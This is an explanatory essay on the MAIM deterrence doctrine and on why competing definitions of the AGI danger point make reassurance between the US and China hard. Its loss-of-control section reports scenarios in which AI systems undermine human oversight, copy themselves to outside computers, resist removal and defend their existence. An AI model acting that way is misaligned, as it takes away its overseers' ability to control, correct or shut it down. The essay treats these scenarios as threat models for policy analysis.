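# Disagreement over where the AGI threshold lies, and what it does to reassurance between states

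## What is preventive sabotage, and why does it need a recognizable danger point?

Preventive sabotage is damage that one state does to another's program to stop a danger that has not yet arrived. Here, the program is an effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all of them. The United States and China lead this work. Some strategists expect that if one of them came close to a system that could overwhelm the other, the state that was behind would try to wreck the project while it still could. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a deterrence doctrine called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on that expectation.

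The danger point is the stage at which a state would consider a rival's AI program dangerous enough to attack. A threshold definition is a written criterion meant to identify that stage, based on a capability, an activity or an amount of computing power. Governments have not agreed on a definition, and experts place the danger point at quite different stages. This disagreement matters most to a state that wants to avoid attack. It may truthfully tell its rival that its program is still years from the point of no return, but the rival may not be reassured because it has an earlier point in mind.

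### Prevention and preemption

Military writers distinguish preventive from preemptive attack. A state preempts when it strikes an enemy whose own attack has begun or is imminent, as Israel judged Egypt's to be in 1967. A state attacks preventively when the threat is more distant but it believes the balance of power is moving against it, perhaps because the other side will soon have a new weapon, and it would rather fight sooner. Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, is the standard example. International law can treat preemption as self-defense but usually forbids prevention.

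Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, applies the idea to AI in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He deliberately defines it loosely, as a state's use of armed force or related means, such as cyberattack, to weaken an adversary ahead of a possible conflict. The definition excludes the tools of normal peaceful competition but clearly covers sabotage of a research program.

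Before a preemptive attack, a government looks for preparations it can see or overhear, but before a preventive one it has to forecast what its rival will be able to do and what the rival will then choose to do. AI makes a rival's future capabilities unusually hard to forecast. Mueller expects outsiders to have trouble monitoring progress toward AGI precisely, and he argues that leaders' beliefs about the rate of progress matter more for stability than the true rate.

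The AI debate often blurs the distinction between preemption and prevention. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls MAIM preemption, though the sabotage it describes would come well before any attack by the rival. The original MAIM paper more accurately calls it preventive.

### Denial, punishment and the promise inside a threat

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act, either by making failure look likely (denial) or by making the consequences look too severe (punishment). Mueller considers both as ways for a state to protect its AI program. For denial, the state could harden its facilities, hide them or build spares. It would have to pay for these measures in advance, they might slow its research, and an attacker could still target whatever it left exposed. Threats to retaliate may cost less, but a rival may doubt them, especially if the sabotage is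 limited or hard to trace.

MAIM applies the logic of denial to AI programs, so a state that bids for dominance can expect its project to be disabled. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that this requires neither retaliation nor proof of who did the damage. They contrast it with nuclear Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), under which each side refrains from a first strike because the other could still destroy it in reply. Retaliation under MAD follows a nuclear attack, which is obvious without an agreed definition, whereas sabotage under MAIM follows a judgment about how far another state's research has progressed.

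Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection to this sort of denial from the RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues, who pointed out that halting a program leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. A state that will lose its program either way may as well race. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats should target especially risky kinds of development, so that the rival has a reason to choose safer methods. This works only if the rival can keep something valuable by complying, and how much it can keep depends on where the danger point is set.

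The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, that the victim of a threat must know which behavior will bring the harm and which will prevent it; the prospect of certain death leaves him no choice to make. In the standard example, from *The Art of Commitment*, "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it carries an unspoken assurance, "And if you stop I won't." Without that assurance the threat backfires, because an enemy who expects an attack anyway has more reason to do the forbidden thing, and to do it faster. A state that expected sabotage whatever it did would likewise have every reason to hurry its AI work and hide it.

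Governments tend to neglect assurances. In *When Do Threats Work?*, Pauly (2025) finds that US National Security Strategy documents since 1987 contain on average thirteen times as many threats as assurances. He also cites counts in which American threats succeeded between 18 and 31 percent of the time, and argues that weak assurances help explain this record. In the 1990s, for example, Iraq's leaders came to believe that cooperating over their weapons programs would never end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and he chose defiance.

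Pauly uses the term "assurance dilemma" for a trade-off in which the steps that make a threat more believable make the promise of restraint less believable. According to *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, a target's belief in that promise depends on the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint. In the Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, Pauly uses "reassurance" more broadly, for rivals coming to see each other as less threatening. By contrast, a state that issues a coercive assurance still means its threat, and has to make the target believe both the threat and the promise of restraint.

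### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues consider two possible outcomes if a rival develops superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of it, the rival gains a military advantage large enough to defeat or disarm a state that could otherwise defend itself or retaliate. If the rival loses control, the system endangers everyone. Because survival is at stake in both cases, they expect every major power to act. They single out intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research by a large population of AIs, as an activity worth deterring.

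Hendrycks and Khoja foresee an escalation ladder that starts with espionage, rises through covert and then open sabotage to physical attacks on facilities, and ends in wider hostilities. They argue that when all other communication has failed, a state can also use an early, limited escalation to show its rival that it has crossed a line.

Both the edge and its suddenness are open to dispute. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same volume as Mueller, argues that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. A country with well-configured nuclear forces would remain extremely difficult to conquer, so a rival with AGI would gain only limited leverage over it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that superintelligence will arrive in one leap. He expects many small steps, uneven across fields, with no single moment that confers absolute hegemony.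 If Fearon and Mazarr are right, states have much less reason to attack. But a leader who expected a leap might still attack, and Mazarr concedes that perceptions will matter at least as much as the facts.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose MAIM, but they also argue that it already describes the situation of the leading AI powers, because sabotage is relatively easy. Other sources make weaker claims. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, proponents of MAIM expect it to become the default regime as nations recognize the possibility. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, modeled partly on MAIM, "may be a default."

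No government has publicly adopted such a doctrine. Mazarr found neither Washington nor Beijing thinking in these terms so far. American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay ahead. Chinese experts, by most reports, see a gradual contest in which applying AI matters as much as building the strongest model. Mueller adds that Beijing might prefer to follow closely behind American firms and spy on what they learn, in which case sabotaging them would cut off its own source of information. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* treats MAIM as an attempt to fill a strategic vacuum, because no modern mechanism compares with MAD. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that MAIM already operates. States may well have the means to damage each other's programs, and could acquire the motive, but deterrence also requires each to understand what the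 other will not tolerate.

Hendrycks and colleagues list defining escalation thresholds among AI's "wicked problems," a planners' term for problems with no definitive formulation and no final solution. Laboratories can't find the right threshold by measurement alone, so states would have to agree on one and probably revise it as the technology changes.

### Where the doctrine relies on a danger point

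Suppose that state A threatens to sabotage state B's AI program if the program becomes too dangerous. If A acts too early, it risks a needless war over a program that might never have harmed it. If A acts too late, B may already be strong enough to prevent the attack. A therefore needs a recognizable danger point, and it must leave enough time before that point, called its warning time, for the sabotage to work.

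According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, stability would require each side to have enough visibility into the other's program and the ability to sabotage it. But state A could have a complete inventory of state B's computers and models and still need a criterion for interpreting it. Mazarr sees no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack. He and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," in which each side studies the other with near-paranoid intensity.

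B has the matching problem, since it can hold back only if it knows what to hold back from. Schelling observed that the physical setting often solves this for deterrent threats, because a trip-wire marks the forbidden ground and both sides can see where the territorial status quo lies. Research has no such boundary, and B's program is already under way when the threat arrives. An order to stop at once would be clear, but B would lose much of its AI industry by obeying. An order to stop before things become dangerous would let B keep more of that industry, but B wouldn't know when to stop.

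B might also test the limit in small steps. Schelling compared such "salami tactics" to a child who, told not to go in the water, dips his feet, then stands in it, then wades, until his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. When activity increases gradually, no single step stands out as the one to respond to. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat tied to a vacuous threshold such as "AGI" would not shape a rival's expectations, but they deny that deterrence needs precise lines set in advance.

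Both states must also recognize compliance when it happens. In Schelling's account, a deterrent assurance normally proves itself over time, as the enemy stays back, nobody shoots, and this confirms the promise. But A has to be able to see that B is staying back. If B stops short of where it believes A's danger point lies, but the real one is earlier, A will see a violation even though B thinks it has complied. If A cannot observe the relevant activity at all, it cannot tell restraint from concealment, so B's restraint does not reassure it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilizing AI projects from acceptable uses, possibly with the help of inspections, but inspectors would also need to know which activities count as destabilizing.

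### Confidence-building measures and statements of distance

Rival states have long used confidence-building measures, which are limited steps such as hotlines, advance notice and inspections that help each side see that the other is not preparing an attack. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the states of both Cold War alliances agreed to give at least 21 days' notice of major maneuvers involving more than 25,000 troops. Both sides could count troops and meant much the same thing by the word.

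Proposals for AI follow the same pattern. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough, and treats the pledges as a base for further confidence-building measures. Hendrycks and Khoja also want transparency and verification, but they expect wary states to accept these measures only under the threat of sabotage.

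A statement of distance is a related form of reassurance. In it, a state discloses, publicly or in a closed meeting, how far its program is from a danger point, either in time ("at least three years") or in capability ("our systems still cannot do this research without human engineers"). If state A has promised to leave alone any program short of the danger point, state B can use such a statement to claim that protection. Verification can help if A suspects that B is lying, but not if B has told the truth about a point that A does not care about.

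Disclosure also carries risks. Pauly notes that targets of coercion fear that their concessions will reveal something new and invite further threats. A state that discloses how far it is from the threshold tells its rival how much time remains to strike.

Specialists do not share a definition of AGI either. The volume by Kreps and colleagues contains five commissioned papers on the AGI race, and its editors did not ask the contributors to agree on a definition. Mueller's definition treats the capacity for autonomous self-improvement as crucial, but the editors leave it out of their list of what most definitions have in common.

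## Which developments have been proposed as the danger point?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (January 2026) summarizes a September 2025 roundtable on AGI and national security at the United States Capitol, attended by about 80 people from government, industry, universities and civil society. One speaker described AGI as cognitive labor that a state could expand at will, like millions of programmers limited only by computing power. Another used the term for "deception machines" that could keep governments and militaries in a lasting fog of war. A third described a system that could "automate the process of automation" by greatly accelerating AI research. A government watching its rival for one of these developments could easily miss the others.

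Published proposals for the danger point fall into five groups: automated AI research, a decisive military edge, human-level generality, particular dangerous capabilities such as cyberattack, and loss of human control. Participants at the roundtable broadly agreed that the risk doesn't depend on a single milestone, and expected it to grow as systems reason better, act more independently and contribute more to research. Even if they are right about the technology, a state planning preventive sabotage still has to choose when to act.

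### Automated AI research

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most exact definition. It defines an AI as "recursive" if it can carry out the entire cycle of AI research and development without human input, and so produce markedly more advanced systems. An intelligence recursion is the same process carried out by a population of AIs, whereas older accounts described a single AI editing itself.

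Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang illustrate the automation of AI research with a single AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, a pace they take to be about that of existing systems. Its developer makes 10,000 copies. If the work divided perfectly, the copies would match a million human researchers. Progress might not speed up in proportion, because the work might have to wait for chips or experimental results. But even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

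This would alarm a rival because a small lead could become a very large one without any "explosion" in capability. Suppose the rival is six months behind when the recursion starts and continues at the old pace. If the leader makes ten years' worth of progress over the next year while the rival makes one, the gap grows to nine and a half years. It would not grow this much if the rival stole the leader's models or automated its own research soon afterwards.

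Experts disagree about how quickly superintelligence would follow. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it took months or years. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the case for months to years, which is that progress has been fairly steady so far and a rival would probably notice research automation as it scaled up. An unexpected algorithmic breakthrough could still surprise the rival. Skeptics quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' background papers doubt that there will be a takeoff at all, because larger systems may cost more without improving proportionally. A state can watch for a while if it expects a takeoff to last years, but it has to act before the recursion begins if it expects days. Delaney adds that a very slow takeoff might never give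 the leader a decisive advantage, in which case nobody would need to attack.

On the strict definition, a program crosses the threshold when its developer no longer needs human researchers. Other proposals set the threshold earlier. The Federation suggests watching for systems that automate "significant portions" of research and development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts an "automated coder". *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?") (Lee, 2026) describes this as AI that can do an AI laboratory's coding in place of people. A laboratory could have such a coder while its scientists still chose every experiment.

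The criterion also covers some programs that might be harmless. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope for an eventual recursion that proceeds slowly, under multilateral supervision and with shared benefits. They also describe a scenario in which an American project outpaces China and keeps control of a recursion but gains neither superintelligence nor a superweapon. In that scenario, global power shifts little, yet Beijing condemns the project as a severe escalation. A state that watched only for automated research, however, would miss a program in which human scientists used ordinary AI assistance to develop a decisive weapon.

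### A decisive military edge

Automated research frightens governments mainly because it might lead to a decisive strategic advantage, which Delaney defines as unrivaled dominance on the world stage, with competitors greatly outmatched militarily. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) identify two conditions under which superintelligence would give its first developer this advantage. Military capability would have to advance extremely fast, because otherwise other states could keep up by building their own systems. The new systems would also have to undermine existing deterrents, above all a rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation.

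Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also describe a lower threshold, "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still work. They distinguish it from a "strategic monopoly", which overturns the nuclear balance as well. A cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure would give subnuclear dominance. A strategic monopoly might come from sensors that exposed submerged missile submarines, AI that located every mobile launcher, or a missile defense good enough to stop retaliation. A state worried about its power grid would therefore object to some programs that a state worried only about its nuclear forces would tolerate.

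The higher tier would probably be hard to reach. Delaney notes that governments can isolate nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that even if swarms of tiny drones attacked missile launchers, dozens of warheads would probably remain usable. A dominant state might also decline to use its advantage. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would almost certainly let a state win, from an overwhelming one, which would let it win with negligible harm to itself. A state with only a decisive advantage might still fear losing a city, or prefer to keep trading.

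A decisive advantage comes too late to serve as the line for action. Katzke and Futerman observe that if the threatened state could still deter its rival after the system was complete, the system would not have conferred a decisive advantage. Any attack therefore has to come earlier, when the threatened state must rely on some other sign, such as automated research or a very large computing project, and predict that a decisive advantage will follow. That prediction may be wrong even if the state has observed the sign correctly.

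The danger point also depends on how the two countries' programs compare. Delaney rejects the idea of a discrete threshold for superintelligence that would make the United States supreme if it got there a week before China. Delaney argues that the gap in capability matters instead. If Chinese systems remained nearly as good as American ones at every stage, China would be unlikely to lose its standing, however advanced both became. Katzke and Futerman similarly treat military advantage as relative.

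On this view, a state could accept a rival's AI program this year and find it intolerable next year, even if the program had barely improved, because the state itself had lost access to chips or followed a failed line of research. Testing only the leader's models would not detect this change, which makes a threshold harder to define.

### Human-level generality

Of the proposed danger points, AGI has the most published definitions. METR's *AGI*, a briefing by an organization that tests AI systems, traces an early one to a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security by Mark Gubrud. He meant systems that rival the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take over from human intelligence "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". In the paper, which the Foresight Institute keeps online, he also wrote that the American military had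 begun to look ahead to possible "global peer competitors". His definition included military use, which most later definitions leave out.

OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which on a plain reading includes physical work. Others define AGI by its economic results, such as $100 billion in profits or 10 percent growth in the world economy. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues object that narrow products like the iPhone also earn billions.

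Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of AGI levels in 2023. An "Emerging" system matches an unskilled person in non-physical tasks, and a "Competent" one matches the median skilled adult. "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The researchers classed ChatGPT and Gemini as Emerging, a rating that predates the current models. The scale is useful for describing progress, but a government that adopted it would still have to decide which level was dangerous.

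Hendrycks, Song and colleagues instead propose a numerical threshold. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's, and they measure those abilities by adapting tests that psychologists use on people. The tests cover ten abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total: knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A score of 100 percent means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. The scheme's website lists no scores for newer models, so GPT-5's score is weak evidence of how the systems of late 2026 would perform.

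A single total can also mislead, as its designers acknowledge. A system could score 90 percent and still be unable to retain anything it learned. Vision, hearing and speed make up 30 percent of the total, so a program that failed all three would score at most 70 percent, even if it could do AI research through text alone. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, notes that the scheme also excludes autonomous agency and leaves open whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when prompted. Both gaps matter to a rival that fears an AI acting independently more than one that scores well on tests.

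Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a scale that starts earlier, with "minimal AGI". The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he defines this as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and that he put the chance of reaching it by 2028 at 50 percent. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI.

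Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). He uses the term to mean human-level cognition across a broad range, and suggests testing whether an AI that knew only the physics of 1911 could derive general relativity. That is close to Legg's full AGI, which would arrive in the early 2030s on Legg's timetable, so the two founders' similar-sounding forecasts refer to different achievements.

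Forecasts from outside the company vary even more. Lee compares the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts AGI in 2027, with an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel's median date was 2050 for AI that surpasses the top tenth of experts on 90 percent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. Some of the 23-year difference may reflect disagreement about the pace of progress, but Benaich's report does not define AGI, so nobody can say how much.

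Some people think AGI has already arrived. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that it had, referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry and co-author of the scoring scheme, replied that Huang had offered no evidence and no definition. Forrester also criticizes Marcus because the requirements he turned to in a bet about AGI look more like superintelligence. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, from Marine Corps University Press, similarly treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. An officer who had learned the term there would hear "AGI is near" as a warning of overwhelming power.

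An AI system's danger does not depend only on how general it is. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state might benefit from spreading AGI through its economy even if it did not develop it first, and that several narrow but superhuman systems could bring similar gains. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject AGI as a basis for policy because abilities develop unevenly, so an AI could threaten national security yet not count as AGI because it cannot fold clothes. Hendrycks and Schmidt later helped write the scoring scheme, but it measures how much of human cognition a system covers and does not treat 100 percent as the point where danger begins.

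### Cyberattack and virology

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want policy to depend on three capabilities instead of AGI: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. The scoring paper defines the two weapons-related capabilities more precisely. "Cyberwarfare AI" can design and carry out complex, multi-stage campaigns against critical infrastructure such as power grids. "Pandemic AI" can engineer and produce new pathogens able to cause a pandemic.

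The attacker has an advantage in both fields. Operators of old industrial systems may leave known flaws open for years, and an intruder needs only one. A hacker could, for instance, switch thermostats on and off in unison to create power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. A pathogen multiplies by itself while scientists are still looking for a treatment.

Virology is nevertheless a poor reason to sabotage another state's program. *Superintelligence Strategy* addresses terrorism through nonproliferation, which means keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and small rogue states. It reserves deterrence by sabotage for destabilizing superweapons and for loss of control of a recursion. An AI with expert knowledge of viruses would therefore be a reason to guard the model closely, and only indirectly a reason to sabotage its owner's program. A cyberweapon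 that could disable a great power's infrastructure is a more natural danger point.

A specific capability seems easier to test for than AGI, but the result depends on the test. Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote in March 2025 that some leading systems without safeguards already beat experts on numerous virology benchmarks. If beating experts on benchmarks is enough, the world passed this danger point before their doctrine was published. METR cites a comparison in which evaluators preferred AI-written plans for chemical and biological weapons to experts' plans 72 percent of the time. But the definition of Pandemic AI requires the AI to produce a working pathogen, which takes more than a good plan.

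Any list of capabilities will also omit weapons nobody has thought of yet. And knowing that a rival has a listed capability tells a state little about the rival's intentions, because defenders search for software flaws with the same skills as attackers, and drug developers need much of the same biology as weapon makers.

### Loss of human control

METR describes loss of control as AI systems operating beyond human oversight, either because people stopped supervising them or because the systems undermined that oversight. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe three ways this could happen. A society may come to depend on AI too heavily to switch it off. Someone may deliberately release a harmful agent without safeguards. Automated research may also advance faster than the measures meant to control it, which they consider highly likely if a state starts a full-speed recursion with existing safeguards.

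Losing control of a superintelligence would endanger a rival even if the developing state had no hostile plans. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence could confer a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when the danger of losing control is greatest. A state that discounted the military threat because it expected slow progress would also have reason to worry less about losing control, at least during recursive self-improvement.

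How clearly the crossing can be identified depends on the route. If an agent copied itself to outside computers and resisted removal, that would be an identifiable event, though perhaps an irreversible one. The scoring paper uses "self-sustaining AI" for a system that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, so a system could meet this description before it escaped. Growing dependence on AI has no single moment of crossing, because it consists of many small decisions that each look sensible.

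A state could instead set its danger point at a level of risk. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that governments in an AI race would accept a risk above ten percent. Compton's colleagues could calculate their risk, but nobody can repeatedly test the later stages of a recursion without risking the disaster itself. Two governments could therefore agree on the acceptable level and still dispute whether a program exceeded it. The criterion also does not cover the danger that many strategists fear most, a powerful system that does exactly what a hostile government tells it.

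### One program under different definitions

The proposed danger points need not arrive in a fixed order. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues say that strategically important kinds of AI could appear before or after AGI. A laboratory might automate cyberattacks and then AI research with a system that still scored well below 100 percent on their AGI scale because it processed images and sound poorly. Two rivals might reach human-level generality within weeks of each other, so that neither had an advantage. Someone might release a destructive agent before any laboratory had automated its research.

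The table applies the main definitions to a hypothetical program whose AI writes nearly all of its developer's code, while human scientists still choose the experiments. The AI does office work about as well as a typical skilled employee but remembers little from one week to the next. It controls robots clumsily, has produced no new weapons, and stops when its operators tell it to.

| Threshold definition | Has the program reached it? | Reason |
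|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Yes | It does the laboratory's coding in place of people |
| Automation of "significant portions" of research | Probably | Coding is a large part of AI research, but "significant" has no agreed size |
| Intelligence recursion | No | Human scientists still choose the experiments |
| Decisive military edge | No | It has no new weapons, and rivals can still retaliate |
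| Gap between rivals | Unknown | The answer depends on the rival's own program |
| 1997 security definition | No | It could not take over most industrial and military operations |
| OpenAI's charter | No | It does not outperform people at most valuable work |
| Google DeepMind's levels | "Competent" | It matches a median skilled adult, and robotics does not count |
| 2025 scoring scheme | No | Poor long-term memory keeps it below 100 percent |
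| Legg's minimal AGI | Arguably | It handles most ordinary cognitive tasks, despite its poor memory |
| Sophisticated cyberattack | Unknown | Its coding skill may carry over, and only testing would show it |
| Expert-level virology | No evidence | Skill at coding says little about biology |
| Loss of human control | No | Its operators can still stop it |

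## Where do the United States and China place it?

Neither government has publicly named a stage at which it would attack the other's AI program. Their official texts, which include a Chinese five-year plan, an American executive order, speeches and press statements, discuss AI in general. Company executives and scientists talk about AGI more often and more precisely, but they would not order the sabotage, and some have a financial interest in what they say. Analysts try to infer each government's views from what its country's firms, scientists and official journals publish.

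Their work has produced a popular contrast, in which Americans expect AGI from software that improves itself and Chinese expect it from machines that learn by acting in the physical world. The evidence for this is good for a number of prominent engineers and scientists, but much thinner for the two countries' leaders.

### American laboratories and officials

The leading American laboratories expect to reach AGI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over its own development. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab calls this their dominant working theory in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, and cites the heads of two companies. In January 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic described a cycle in which AI that is good at coding and research produces the next generation of models. He thought AI might do most or all of a software engineer's current work within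 six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI is aiming for an AI that builds its own successor in 2028. Researchers at these companies mostly expect AI to automate coding first, though some people think project management and the other messy parts of running a laboratory will take longer to automate.

If the theory is right, whoever automates research first wins, and Chinese work on robots or cheap open models hardly matters. In an essay on American leadership in AI, Anthropic expects transformative systems by 2028 and considers access to chips the most important ingredient. It attributes the near-parity of Chinese models to talent, loopholes in export controls, and large-scale copying of American models' capabilities. Anthropic competes with those models, and its essay argues for keeping America ahead. The essay is decent evidence of what one laboratory believes, but a poor guide to what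 Washington would do.

Some of this thinking reached officials. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* links the chip export controls of October 2022 to a handful of people, among them Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. After ChatGPT appeared that November, key members of the Biden administration grew more worried about AGI. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, later called for a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, and added that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". That definition covers both human-level generality and superintelligence, two stages that could be years apart.

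The Trump administration's vocabulary is even less helpful. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that on September 29, 2026, the president signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order gave regulators 60 days to write a legal definition. If the term covers everything that agencies used to call AI, including ordinary chatbots, it can't mark a danger point.

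A spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry had already said of the name change that Beijing "respects the U.S. formulation", according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The remark was a courtesy and did not commit Beijing to any particular meaning. Diplomats at the US-China dialogue on the subject can now use the same phrase for different things without noticing.

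Trump's own remarks have shifted. On September 26 he said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and compared fears of AI to hoaxes (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He also opposed cooperating with China because, he said, America was "leading by a lot". On November 20, the day after he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he announced that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails". *Trump on superintelligence*, by the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), compares the two governments' accounts of the meeting and finds that China's was short and added little detail. A Chinese analyst could not tell from Trump's statements at what point the United States thinks AI becomes dangerous, and would have trouble predicting which of them will still hold next spring.

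### A proposal to plan for stopping Chinese AGI

The most direct American discussion of when to intervene is Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Stokes assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, and defines it as AI that can perform at human level on a wide variety of tasks. He recommends that American officials rehearse a decision to intervene against a Chinese AGI program, including the timing and the means. He also wants Washington to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, and to put AGI on the agenda of talks with Beijing.

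The options Stokes raises include diplomacy, espionage, cyberattack and military strikes on Chinese data centers, and the strikes could come before China had AGI. At an online event in early September, he said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared the task to the early study of nuclear weapons, when policymakers learned the science and then worked out its implications for policy. Planners would also have to weigh the risk that strikes would lead to a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, replied that striking data centers over how China might one day use them would be "the height of recklessness".

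Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration and does not speak for the current one, but that distinction may not reassure a Chinese reader much.

His choice of danger point also fits awkwardly with the rest of his argument. He denies that building AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, and would sometimes fail. If so, China might be little more dangerous with human-level AI than before. Stokes also allows that AGI may not emerge as a discrete or observable event, so players in his exercise could spend much of their time deciding what would count as its arrival.

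The laboratories' theory implies a different trigger. A Chinese system that automated AI research but could do little else would alarm anyone who shares Amodei's view, but it would not meet Stokes's definition. Stokes thinks a surprise Chinese breakthrough might come from fields such as robotics, which look largely irrelevant to people who expect software to improve itself.

### The Chinese idea of AGI with a body

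Zhang Peng, the head of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, describes the road to AGI as a closed loop. Engineers first build a "brain" that can handle language and images and make judgments about the physical world, then give it hands and feet. The system predicts what will happen, acts, and uses the result to update its own model. For example, a robot carrying a full cup of water might predict that it can turn quickly without spilling any. If it spills half the water, it can use that result to predict better next time.

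Qian finds parts of this loop throughout Chinese AI. One part is the world model, a system that simulates the physical consequences of an action before taking it. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-affiliated laboratory, predicted that world models would become the main pathway to AGI in 2026. Another is embodied AI, or AI in robots. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, considers it crucial to AI's understanding of the physical world. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University expects AI to pass through three stages: language models that interact with people, agents that interact with the virtual world, and robots that interact with the physical one.

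Wu Yongming, the chief executive of Alibaba, wants the physical stage because text and images contain only what people have already expressed. He expects AI to surpass its training only by gathering experience of its own. Local governments have paid for "boot camps" in which hundreds of robots practice real tasks and collect such data. American executives offer timelines in months, but Qian judges that the Chinese loop will take far longer to close.

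*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) had also found China's top state-funded institutes exploring embodied alternatives to large models as a route to AGI. Qian thinks a shortage of chips helps explain the preference. If AGI came mainly from automated coding, Chinese firms would face a bottleneck they can't quickly remove, but China would have an advantage if AGI depended on robots and factories. This is plausible, but it is Qian's interpretation of motives. Some of the public statements also served a commercial purpose. Zhang Peng, for example, described his loop in an interview just before Z.ai sold shares to the public.

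### The Five-Year Plan and a change of meaning

The best official evidence is one passage in China's 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026. In Qian's translation, the planners encourage innovation in multimodal AI, AI agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, and want the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". In the next sentence, they promote general-purpose large models alongside industry-specific ones.

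The Chinese term for AGI in that passage is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The last four characters mean artificial intelligence, and 通用 can mean either "general" or "general-purpose". Qian argues that when Beijing used the term in 2017, a reader could safely take it to mean AI with many uses, such as one program that serves both a bank and a hospital. That reading no longer works in 2026, because the planners have a separate term for general-purpose large models, 通用大模型, and list the two as separate goals.

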